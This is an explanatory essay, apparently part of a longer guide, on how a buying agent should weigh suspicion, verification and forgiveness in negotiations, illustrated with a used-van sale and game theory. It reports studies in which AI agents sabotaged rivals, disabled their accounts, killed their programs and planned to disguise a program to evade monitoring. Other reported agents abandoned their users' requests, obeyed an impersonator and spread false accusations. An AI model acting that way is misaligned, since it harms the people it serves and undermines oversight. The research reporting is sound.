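A van seller can also give things that no contract requires, such as a warning about a door that sticks or a spare set of shelves. A buyer who shows distrust may lose these. But an inspection doesn't restrict what the seller can do, and buyers of used vans often ask for one, so it should offend less than the minimum did. The results are a better argument against token precautions, such as making the seller's agent promise five times that it is telling the truth, because these signal distrust without protecting anyone.

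The wording of a request for an inspection can matter as much as the inspection's price. Suppose the caterer's agent asks so accusingly that a tenth of honest sellers leave, while every cheat stays and hopes to pass. Losing those sellers costs the caterer an average of $270 per honest seller, almost as much as the inspection. The inspection is then worth requesting only if the chance of a failing unit is above about 9%, rather than 5%.

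Suspicion can also start a conflict where none existed. In 1994, the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer used the term *sinister attribution error* for the tendency to see hostile intent in other people's conduct without good reason. He argued that people are especially prone to it when they feel watched or are unsure of their standing, because they brood over what others are up to. If the seller's agent takes six hours to answer a question about the compressor, it may be inventing a story, or it may be waiting for the seller to reply from work. An agent that always assumes the first explanation may respond with a threat, which gives the other side a real reason to be hostile.

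In its August 2026 report on multi-agent systems, Anthropic described something similar between copies of the same model. In each run, three agents worked on the same software, each with instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The agents were only following incompatible instructions, but all the models tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own, and the conflict escalated.

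The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, meaning all three agents agreed on how to resolve the conflict. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, explained their instructions to one another and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had not.

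The 98% figure measures how the conflicts ended, so it captures little of the harm done before that. Some truces came only after one Mythos agent had shut the others out and then undone this. Anthropic warns that models better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action sooner. A truce can also be bad for a principal. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between their programming languages, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for.

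These agents worked on a shared system and did not represent rival parties. Each could undo the others' work, whereas a seller's agent normally cannot touch anything that belongs to the caterer, so retaliation in a sale is likely to be milder, such as a higher price or a refusal to deal. The initial mistake carries over more easily to a sale. Anthropic blames the worst escalation on the older models' repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. A buyer's agent has less excuse for this failure, since it knows from the start that the seller's agent has conflicting instructions, which explain most friction without any bad faith.

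### Whether an AI can be insulted

A buyer's agent can lose something by accusing and threatening another AI agent, according to Jared Curhan of the MIT Sloan School of Management. In MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), he rejects the conventional wisdom that offence matters only between people because AI agents have no pride and unlimited patience. His evidence is more than 180,000 negotiations from a competition that he and Michelle Vaccaro ran with colleagues.

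For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The researchers told the agents that they could walk away, and another model scored each set of instructions for warmth from 0 to 100.

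Warm agents reached a deal significantly more often. They also earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues. When negotiations ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. Warmth therefore helped mainly by preventing negotiations from breaking down.

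One contestant told an agent to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it reached so few deals that it struggled to gain much for itself. A more successful agent was told to behave like a therapist and build rapport, but also to use whatever it learned to get as much value as it could out of the deal. The other agents responded to its warmth even though it was a tactic.

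A ruthless agent can get better prices and still earn less on average if it completes fewer deals. Suppose it gains $3,500 from each van it buys but completes only 70% of its negotiations, while a friendly agent gains $3,000 and completes 90%. The ruthless agent then earns an average of $2,450 per negotiation, and the friendly one earns $2,700.

The evidence has weaknesses. Contestants chose their own instructions, so those who wrote warm ones may also have been better at writing instructions in general. Every negotiation was a single encounter, and a newer model might react differently from GPT-4o-mini. But an agent that can walk away doesn't need feelings to do so. It may have learned from human writing how people respond to a bully, or it may judge that a bully will not offer acceptable terms.

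Project Swap, the exchange of books between Anthropic employees, gave the opposite result, but the ruthless agents led by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants had ranked ten books, so if the scale rises evenly from the last book to the first, that lead is about a fifth of one place. Some of the gain may have come from other agents' losses, because 凤凰网 reports that some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their list so that every agent could get one.

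Anthropic also measured how well the agents knew their own principals. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its principal 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. An agent that bargained ruthlessly for a book was therefore quite often pursuing the wrong one. The market fell short mostly because agents lacked this kind of information, and asking the principal a few more questions might have helped more than bargaining harder.

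The two results may differ because a failed negotiation did more harm in one setting than in the other. In the competition, each pair of agents met once, and an agent that drove its counterpart away got nothing from that encounter. On a trading floor, an agent that offends one counterpart can usually try another. Similarly, a caterer who can choose from twenty suitable vans risks less by being harsh than one who has found a single van and needs it this week. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, and the models and instructions also differed.

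Both experiments also failed to separate suspicion from manner. A ruthless agent could demand $18,500 and still believe everything it was told about the compressor, while a warm one could believe none of it. The competition therefore doesn't show that careful agents lose deals, and Project Swap doesn't show that suspicion helps. A proper test would give a buyer's agent the same offers in every negotiation and separately vary whether it is polite and whether it asks for proof.

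An AI agent usually represents a person, who can be insulted even if the agent can't be. The seller may read the messages afterwards, or the seller's agent may report that the buyer called the invoice a forgery. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the competition's agents. These people's ratings correlated at 0.54 with those from other AI agents, so an agent that AI counterparts dislike will often annoy people too. The agent that used prompt injection gained a lot, but almost nine tenths of the other agents left their counterparts more satisfied. The competition had no second round, whereas a caterer may want the seller's help a month after the sale.

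It is also unsettled whether the counterpart agent can itself be wronged. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the welfare interests of AI models as uncertain and contested. They studied how five models treat other models in seven settings, and found behaviour consistent with concern for the others' welfare, most often from Claude Opus 4.8. That model showed more of this behaviour when the other model expressed more distress and when helping required less sacrifice. The researchers cannot tell whether real concern caused the behaviour. But some models respond to another agent's apparent distress, so a buyer's agent should consider that its tone may affect what a counterpart does next.

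### Errors that never get corrected

An agent usually finds out when it has trusted a cheat, but not when it has refused an honest seller. In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning studied how this imbalance affects people. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money. They underestimated how many were trustworthy, even when accurate estimates earned them money.

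Some participants then learned how every stranger had behaved, some learned this only about the strangers they had trusted, and some learned nothing. The first group became less cynical than the other two. People find out when they have trusted a cheat but not when they have turned away an honest person, so they keep their low opinion of others.

An agent buying vans may never discover that it is too distrustful. Suppose it believes that 40% of sellers are dishonest when the true figure is 2%. With no inspector available, it refuses every van, never learns how any of them would have performed, and still believes 40% a year later. An agent that believes 2% when the true figure is 40% will soon revise its estimate, because if it buys five vans unseen, it has a 92% chance of getting at least one that fails.

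A few purchases could correct the second agent's error. Suppose it holds its belief as firmly as if it had met ten sellers and found four of them dishonest. After buying three sound vans, it would lower its estimate of the share of dishonest sellers to 31%, which is below the one-third threshold for buying unseen. It would expect to lose about $870 in total on those three purchases, but three purchases in this market gain about $8,500 on average. A service that buys vans for hundreds of caterers could easily afford the experiment, while a single caterer has little reason to pay for knowledge that mainly helps later buyers.

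Inspections avoid this problem because they reveal the condition of sound and failing vans alike, which is another reason to inspect rather than refuse. Even at an estimate of 40%, an inspection that never errs is worth $1,500 on average to the caterer, and each sound van it finds is evidence that the agent's estimate may be too high.

Developers can make the problem worse if they count only the frauds an agent lets through, because an agent that never bought anything would have a perfect record. Its principal might even be grateful for the warnings, since the seller wouldn't call to say the van was fine. To detect this error, the developer could check whether later buyers complained about a random sample of the rejected vans, and treat a van that runs well for its next owner as evidence that the agent was too strict.

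A suspicious agent can also create evidence that seems to prove it right. In the earlier calculation, a seller's refusal of any inspection raised the probability of bad faith from 3% to 38%, because only 2% of honest sellers refused. If an accusatory request makes 20% of honest sellers refuse, the same refusal raises the probability only to about 6%. An agent that ignores the effect of its own tone will still conclude 38%, mistaking an honest seller's reaction to the accusation for a sign of bad faith.

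This is worse when many buyers use copies of the same model. Anthropic notes that agents in the same situation vary less than people do. In one of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. If an honest seller's clumsy English looked suspicious to one copy, it would probably look suspicious to the next hundred. A few human buyers would probably take the chance and discover that the van was sound.

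### Why a single dial cannot fix both errors

The August 2026 report by Anthropic argues that a developer who corrects a gullible agent by making it more doubtful of everyone would only replace one error with another. The report pairs the experiment in which one of four scouts lied with a *hidden-profile* task, in which the agents had to give proper weight to a fact that only one of them knew.

In each hidden-profile task, four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The researchers divided the facts so that the evidence all four shared favoured the wrong option, while the facts that should have decided the vote were each known to only one agent. To choose correctly, each agent had to recognise that its own information was important, and the others had to believe it.

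Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 discussions. Groups of the other models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. These groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the shared evidence pointed the wrong way.

The result reflects more than distrust, because some agents never mentioned their fact and so gave the others nothing to disbelieve. Studies of human groups find the same silence. But when an agent did share its fact, the group's error was to favor what everyone already knew over one honest report. More doubt about individual reports would probably have made this error worse, though more trust in them would have helped the lying scout.

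Anthropic therefore argues that trust has to be conditional. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness, and people who mislead others lose their reputation. These institutions make lying riskier and false statements easier to catch, without requiring anyone to be a better judge of character. According to the report, agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. That claim is too strong for a sale like the van's, where the seller can be sued or lose a good rating, but it fits an agent whose owner nobody can find.

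The argument applies to raising or lowering trust in everyone at once, which is known in signal detection theory as shifting the criterion. It doesn't mean that more vigilance always requires less openness. Mythos 5 did well on both tests. It chose the right route about 85% of the time even when the bad scout lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

The caterer's agent might face a hidden profile of its own. Suppose that, according to three buying guides, the cooling unit in this model of van tends to fail after eight years, and the van is nine years old. Only the seller's agent reports that a garage replaced the unit last spring with one from another manufacturer. An agent that trusts the majority will reject a sound van, and one that believes the last thing it heard may buy a failing one. The guides don't cover this van's repair history, and the seller wants to make the sale, so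 the agent should ask for the new unit's serial number and check it with the garage.

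## What to do with a suspicion, and how trust is restored

A suspicious agent can do many things short of ending the deal, such as asking a question, holding back a detail or changing the terms of payment. Most of these do little harm to an honest counterpart. The table lists eight responses, roughly from least to most burdensome.

| Response | What triggers it | Cost if the counterpart is honest | Can the agent undo it? |
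|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a neutral question | A gap in an important claim | A few minutes | There is nothing to undo |
| Check the claim | A risk that justifies the price of the check | A fee and some delay | No refund, but the deal survives |
| Disclose less | Doubt about how the counterpart will use a detail | Slower bargaining | Yes, by disclosing it later |
| Require a safeguard | A serious loss that checks cannot rule out | Later payment, perhaps a fee | Yes, until both sides sign |
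| Tell the principal | A decision beyond the agent's authority or knowledge | The principal's time, and perhaps a bad impression of the seller | Only partly |
| Suspend the deal | Strong doubt that new evidence could settle, or signs of an attack | Delay, and perhaps a lost sale | Yes, if the goods are still for sale |
| Walk away | No available safeguard makes the deal worthwhile | Both sides' gain from the deal | Sometimes |
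| Report the counterpart | Solid evidence of misconduct that could hurt others | Damage to its reputation and business | Rarely in full |

The agent need not use these responses in order. If a message contains planted instructions, the agent should suspend the deal at once, and if the caterer is at the screen, asking the caterer is easier than an inspection. The thresholds calculated earlier show when a check or a refusal is worthwhile. When two responses protect the caterer equally well, the agent should choose the one it can undo, because its suspicion may be wrong.

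### Asking for proof without accusing

The van seller's first message mentioned a recent service, a second buyer and a deadline of tonight, and the probability of bad faith after it was 3%. The caterer's agent can reply: "Thanks for the quick answer. Which garage serviced the cooling unit, and what did it find?" An honest seller will take this as an ordinary question. Asking "Can you prove that the service really happened?" would request much the same information but imply that the seller is lying.

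If the seller's agent cannot name the garage, the probability rises to 11%, which justifies an inspection. The caterer's agent can give its real reason: "The price depends on the cooling unit, so we would like a mechanic to test it before we pay. We will cover the fee. What time tomorrow would suit the seller?" It should not say that the caterer has every van inspected unless this is true. It can leave out the wedding the caterer has to supply on Saturday, since mentioning it would reveal how urgently the caterer needs a van.

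After a good result, the agent should relax its precautions again. If a test that catches four in five failing units finds nothing wrong, the chance of a failing unit falls from 11% to about 2.4%, close to the original 2%. The agent then has little reason to keep insisting on other safeguards against a failing unit.

If no mechanic is free, the agent can offer $15,000 on collection and $6,000 in escrow for a month, and ask, "If that doesn't suit the seller, is there another way for us to test the unit?" This lets the other side suggest a solution that the caterer's agent has not thought of.

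If the seller refuses every test and every safeguard, the probability rises from 11% to 71%, using the earlier figures for a refused inspection. The signs may overlap, so the refusal may add less evidence than those figures assume. But even if it multiplies the odds by only 5 instead of 20, the probability is 38%, still too high for buying unseen. The agent should tell the caterer what it asked, what the other side answered and what it recommends. If the caterer agrees, the agent can write to the seller: "We can't go ahead without a test of the unit. Our offer stands until Friday if one becomes possible." If none does, the agent can withdraw after Friday without giving an opinion of the seller's honesty.

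None of this justifies a report to the marketplace, because at 71%, almost three in ten sellers who behaved this way would be honest. A forged invoice would justify one. If the garage confirmed that it had never issued the invoice, the caterer could send it to the marketplace with the garage's reply and any explanation from the seller. The marketplace could then find out who had forged it.

### Why suspicion does not justify lying or sabotage

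An agent that suspects a lie should not lie back, for example by inventing a cheaper van or sending a false payment confirmation to gain time. If the suspicion is mistaken, an inspection does little harm, but a lie may do an honest seller serious harm. At a 38% probability of bad faith, the agent would be deceiving an honest seller in 62 of every 100 such cases. It can protect itself without lying by withholding information, insisting on a test or leaving. A lie could also expose the caterer to a legal claim, and it would give the seller good reason to distrust everything the agent said afterwards.

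The agent will seldom have proof that the seller's agent is cheating. The seller's agent may be passing on someone else's lies or be under an attacker's control, so retaliation may hurt another victim. This is a reason to treat it honestly, even if a proven cheat has no right to honest treatment. If the caterer wants to trap a fraudster, the police are better placed to do it.

In Anthropic's experiment with agents that had conflicting instructions, the agents wrongly assumed that the others were hostile and retaliated. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone.

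### Acting on an accurate suspicion

An agent that correctly identifies a bad counterpart may still fail to act on that knowledge. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues studied this in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), using a negotiation framework called TASMAN. Five AI agents, representing parties such as a delivery company, a city transport department and a couriers' guild, had to agree on the terms of a project. A deal settled five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible deals. Each agent had private scores for the options and a minimum total that a deal had to reach.

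The agents took turns proposing a deal, and the first proposal to get four of the five votes became final. If none passed within 15 rounds, the game ended without a deal. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail and hid this behind plausible preferences. The other four could always outvote it, because every game had at least seven deals that met the minimums of all four. In the main setting, two of these four were hard bargainers, instructed to hold out for more than their minimum. A second setting had only one hard bargainer.

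The same five parties played 20 games in a row, and the researchers ran ten such series in each condition. After each game, the agents rated their trust in one another from 0 to 1. Only these ratings carried over to the next game. In one version, the agents counted good and bad acts, and a formula turned the counts into a rating. In the others, they applied five fixed measures or chose their own criteria.

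Sarker and colleagues focused on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game of the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest rating in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. But the ratings alone did not significantly increase the share of games that ended in a deal for either model. Some agents also received guidance on using the ratings, such as settling for an acceptable offer from trusted parties and no longer pursuing a vote they would never win. The table shows the share of games with a deal when agents chose their own criteria.

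| Model and setting | No ratings | Ratings only | Ratings and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |

The researchers call the unused value of these ratings the *trust-agreement gap*:

gap = highest chance of a deal with the same model and ratings, under any instruction for using them − actual chance of a deal

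Nobody can try every possible instruction, but any instruction that improves results shows that the gap is at least as large as the improvement. To measure this minimum, the researchers gave Grok the guidance together with ratings it had formed without guidance. With one hard bargainer, the share of deals rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had formed the ratings. With two hard bargainers, it rose by 3.5 to 8 points, which could have been chance.

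The guidance worked only when the ratings were informative. When every rating was fixed at 0.5, agreement was lower than without ratings in three of the four combinations of model and setting. Random ratings made no significant difference.

In many failed games, an honest agent proposed terms that all four honest parties could accept, but a hard bargainer and the saboteur both rejected them. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed games with ratings and in up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of these cases that its own vote would decide the outcome.

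The caterer's agent could make a similar mistake if it recognised an unreliable seller but kept haggling while an honest seller's van went to someone else. The comparison is limited because a saboteur who wants no deal behaves differently from a cheat who wants a bad one. The problem may also depend on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in more than 94% of games without any ratings, so they had little to gain from them.

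Ratings can also penalize hard bargaining. When Gemini rated parties on the five fixed measures, most of the proposals it voted on from parties it distrusted came from honest hard bargainers. In the version that counted good and bad acts, agents were instructed not to treat firmness or rejections alone as evidence against anyone. That is a sensible rule for any agent that keeps a record of its counterparts.

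### How much to forgive

An honest counterpart can appear to cheat, for example when a delivery gets lost or a message arrives garbled. Game theorists use the repeated *prisoner's dilemma* to study how to recover from such errors. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the game is repeated, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

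*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Anatol Rapoport suggested this strategy, which became famous by winning Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. But it works badly when there are errors. Suppose a buyer and a supplier both use it, and a delivery gets lost. The buyer retaliates in the next round, the supplier retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

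Another error can end the feud or turn it into mutual defection, which gives each player only 1 point. A formula in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) gives a long-run average of 2.25 points if mistaken defections and mistaken cooperation are equally likely. The average is the same however rare the errors are, because each error can start a feud that lasts until the next one.

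*Generous tit-for-tat* also returns cooperation, but it forgives a defection with probability *q*. A higher *q* ends feuds sooner, but if it is too high, the other player can profit by defecting on purpose. A player who defects once gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and the defector, who is now cooperating again, gets 0 instead of 3. The defection does not pay if:

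3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, so *q* ≤ 1/3

A player who always defects gets 5 points when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*q*. This must not exceed the 3 points from steady cooperation:

1 + 4*q* ≤ 3, so *q* ≤ 1/2

Both conditions hold only if *q* is at most 1/3, so the generous player should forgive one defection in three. Between two such players, a single error leads to two retaliations on average, and the chance of more than four is 13%.

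Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe a 1992 computer experiment in which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found the same rate. Molander had derived the formula earlier. The experiment started with 100 strategies, and the more successful ones became more common over time. Strategies close to constant defection spread first. A near-copy of tit-for-tat then overtook them, and finally the strategy closest to forgiving one defection in three drove out all the others. In Discover, Sigmund advised always remembering a good turn and occasionally trying to forgive a bad one.

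The limit on forgiveness is lower when the players may not meet again. If another round follows with probability *w*, the threat of retaliation shrinks in proportion, and the first condition becomes *q* ≤ 1 − 2/(3*w*). The limit is 33% when another round is certain, 26% when *w* is 90%, and zero when *w* is two thirds. Below two thirds, even certain retaliation does not deter a single defection.

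If the caterer buys fish from the same supplier every week, it can overlook an occasional bad delivery. But it needs only one van, and if the cooling unit fails, it will have no later deals with the seller in which to recover the $6,000. The caterer's agent can still forgive small errors during the sale, such as a wrong service date that the seller's agent corrects, as long as a mechanic tests the unit before the caterer pays. The agent should be generous about such mistakes while limiting how much the caterer could lose.

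### How models recover from errors

Language models can resume cooperating after an opponent defects, at least in simple games. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a test in which an agent's opponent defected in one round and cooperated again in the next. The agent retaliated, then went back to cooperating. It also became less cooperative as the last round approached, as the theory predicts.

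A long memory can prevent this recovery. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two past rounds, but only 21% when it saw 80. According to the researchers, one bad move provokes retaliation, and the record of that retaliation keeps prompting more. Cooperation recovered substantially when the researchers replaced the visible history with an equally long one made of invented cooperative rounds.

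An agent that records whether a problem was resolved can stop reacting to a late delivery once the supplier has made good on it. Deleting the agent's records would be a poor remedy because the agent would then forgive real cheats as well.

In the cooperative game that Chen used to measure trust, models regained trust in a teammate more slowly than they had first formed it. The timing of failures also affected recovery. After two failures in consecutive games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the work of the teammate that had failed. When the same two failures were further apart, it aimed 24% there, about the same as after a single failure. After a single failure, both Claude models also checked teammates that had done nothing wrong. A caterer's agent with this habit might suspect the next five sellers because one had lied.

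An apology is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted again. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents running the same model the result of a prisoner's dilemma round, then let each agent apologise before choosing its next move. When one Mistral Large 3 agent had exploited the other and neither knew of earlier rounds, both apologised and then defected in all 30 trials. Claude Opus 4.8's apologies were more informative. After defecting, it cooperated about 73% of the time when it apologised and 41% when it didn't.

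GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always cooperated after apologising for their own defection, but their counterparts cooperated only 66% and 46% of the time. In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take on part of the other's penalty. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 or Gemini took on part of the penalty after a one-sided defection, but not when Claude or Mistral did. The agents chose whether to apologise or take on part of the penalty, so the experiments do not show that either caused the cooperation. If the van seller's agent apologises for a false service date, the caterer's agent should accept the apology politely and base its trust on the corrected invoice or the inspection.

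A suspicious agent should also leave an honest counterpart a way to clear itself. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posing as the owner of two agents emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents rightly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the supposedly compromised account. They also rejected every other form of proof, so an owner who really had lost his accounts could not have regained their trust. The caterer's agent can avoid this by naming evidence it would accept, such as a test by an independent mechanic.

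### Warnings from other agents

A warning from another buyer's agent could save the caterer from a bad purchase. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) shows that public gossip about past conduct can sustain cooperation among self-interested agents, because those who treat one agent badly may lose the help of others. *Agents of Chaos* describes a useful warning. A researcher tested whether two agents, Doug and Mira, would move files for someone other than their owner. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two agents discussed the requests, Doug pointed out the pattern, and Mira asked their owner how cautious to be. Mira also announced a stricter policy, but the researchers found no lasting record of it in Mira's memory.

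The same study shows how easily an agent can spread a false accusation. A researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash and falsely told it that a named person was trying to harm him and others. On the researcher's instructions, Ash emailed the warning to its whole contact list and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post failed only because Ash's account was suspended for an unrelated reason. In another case, an outsider added a list of "banned members" and their supposed offences to a document that Ash followed. Ash then removed people from the chat server, including some of the researchers.

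Corrections may not reach everyone who hears such claims. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a false statement can spread quickly through much of a network in which agents pass messages to one another, and that no central authority can revoke it. An honest van seller who is falsely accused might lose buyers for months without knowing why.

An agent should therefore treat a warning as limited evidence. Suppose 30% of bad-faith sellers and 3% of honest ones are accused of fraud. An accusation then raises the probability that a seller is acting in bad faith from 2% to 17%, which justifies an inspection but not a refusal to deal. If a second agent repeats the accusation and the caterer's agent counts it as independent evidence, the probability rises to 67%. If rivals learn to make false accusations and 15% of honest sellers are accused, a single accusation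 raises the probability from 2% to only about 4%.

The caterer's agent should ask who saw the misconduct and whether any document supports the claim, and it should let the seller respond. When it issues its own warning, it should state facts, such as that the garage had no record of the van, and avoid calling the seller a fraud. Warning a marketplace is better than warning many other agents because a marketplace can investigate and withdraw a false report.

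### Institutions or individual judgment

Anthropic argues that institutions support trust between people, and agents still lack such institutions. Anthropic also found that its models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but tended not to act on this unless prompted. It concludes that developers need to create environments in which agents learn from social pressure and redesign the systems in which agents meet.

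Unlike an individual buyer's agent, a marketplace can compare hundreds of a seller's deals, verify who owns an account and exclude a cheat, and a court can order compensation. These measures also reduce the need for suspicion. If identity checks cut the share of bad-faith van sellers from 2% to 0.5%, the chance that a seller who could not name the garage was acting in bad faith would fall from 7.5% to 2%. The buyer could then skip the inspection, and honest sellers would not have to wait for it.

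Reputation deters cheating only when the seller cannot easily replace it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model a good reputation as capital that brings in future business, which a seller can preserve or cash in by cheating once and starting again. Suppose a dealer's reputation is worth $10,000 in future profit, and selling a failing van gains $3,000. Cheating doesn't pay if the dealer loses the whole $10,000. But if the dealer can open a new account for $100 and soon recover all but $2,000, the loss is only $2,100 and cheating pays. A better reputation can also increase the temptation to cheat, because it attracts larger deals.

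Early evidence on reputation systems for agents is discouraging. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries of agents' identities and ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found apparently fake feedback, from one party using many identities, on 81% of the valid agents that offered a service on Ethereum. In a simulated market that relied on reputation alone, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that every seller planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating would no longer matter. The study measured the sellers' intentions, and real markets seldom have a known last day, but a seller about to leave a real market has the same incentive.

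Legal liability can fill part of this gap, because a person who opens a new account still owes damages for harm done through the old one. But there must be an identifiable person or company behind the agent, and the loss must be large enough to pursue. A caterer might sue over a $6,000 loss but not over a $12 book. *Agents of Chaos* points out that responsibility may be unclear when an agent follows a stranger's harmful request, since the stranger, the owner and the developers all contributed.

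Marketplace rules can handle smaller disputes at lower cost. A rule that holds payment until the buyer has tested the van would protect the caterer without anyone having to judge the seller's character, and honest sellers would not be insulted because it applies to everyone. The operator may still favour whichever side pays its fees, and cheats will adapt to fixed rules, so the agent has to judge whatever the rules do not cover, such as whether the seller's explanation fits the van. When no marketplace guarantees a deal, the agent should demand more safeguards of its own.

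### When to ask the principal

The caterer knows things the agent can't find out by investigating, such as whether the business can manage without a van until Friday. The agent should ask when it needs such knowledge, when a step exceeds its authority, or when an error would be expensive and hard to reverse. It should also tell the caterer if someone claims to speak for the caterer or asks the agent to keep a secret. It usually shouldn't ask the caterer whether the seller is honest, because the caterer has less evidence than the agent.

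The agents in *Agents of Chaos* often consulted their owners at the wrong times. They tended to request detailed instructions even when told to act independently. But one agent, Ash, did not consult its owner before resetting its email setup at a stranger's request to hide a secret, and it lost access to its mail.

Constant questions take up the caterer's time and can lose the caterer the deal, for example if another buyer takes the van while the caterer is asleep. Indecision was also harmful in Chen's game, which eliminated a random agent whenever nobody in the team would commit to an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked its teammates' work three times as often as GPT-5.1 but survived only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Indecision caused 99% of Gemini's eliminations.

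The caterer can prevent many interruptions by setting limits in advance. For example, the agent may spend up to $500 on inspections but must not release more than $15,000 before a test. When the agent has to ask, it should combine its questions and recommend an answer: "The seller refuses every test of the cooling unit. I recommend leaving this van and viewing two others tomorrow. Do you need one before Friday?"
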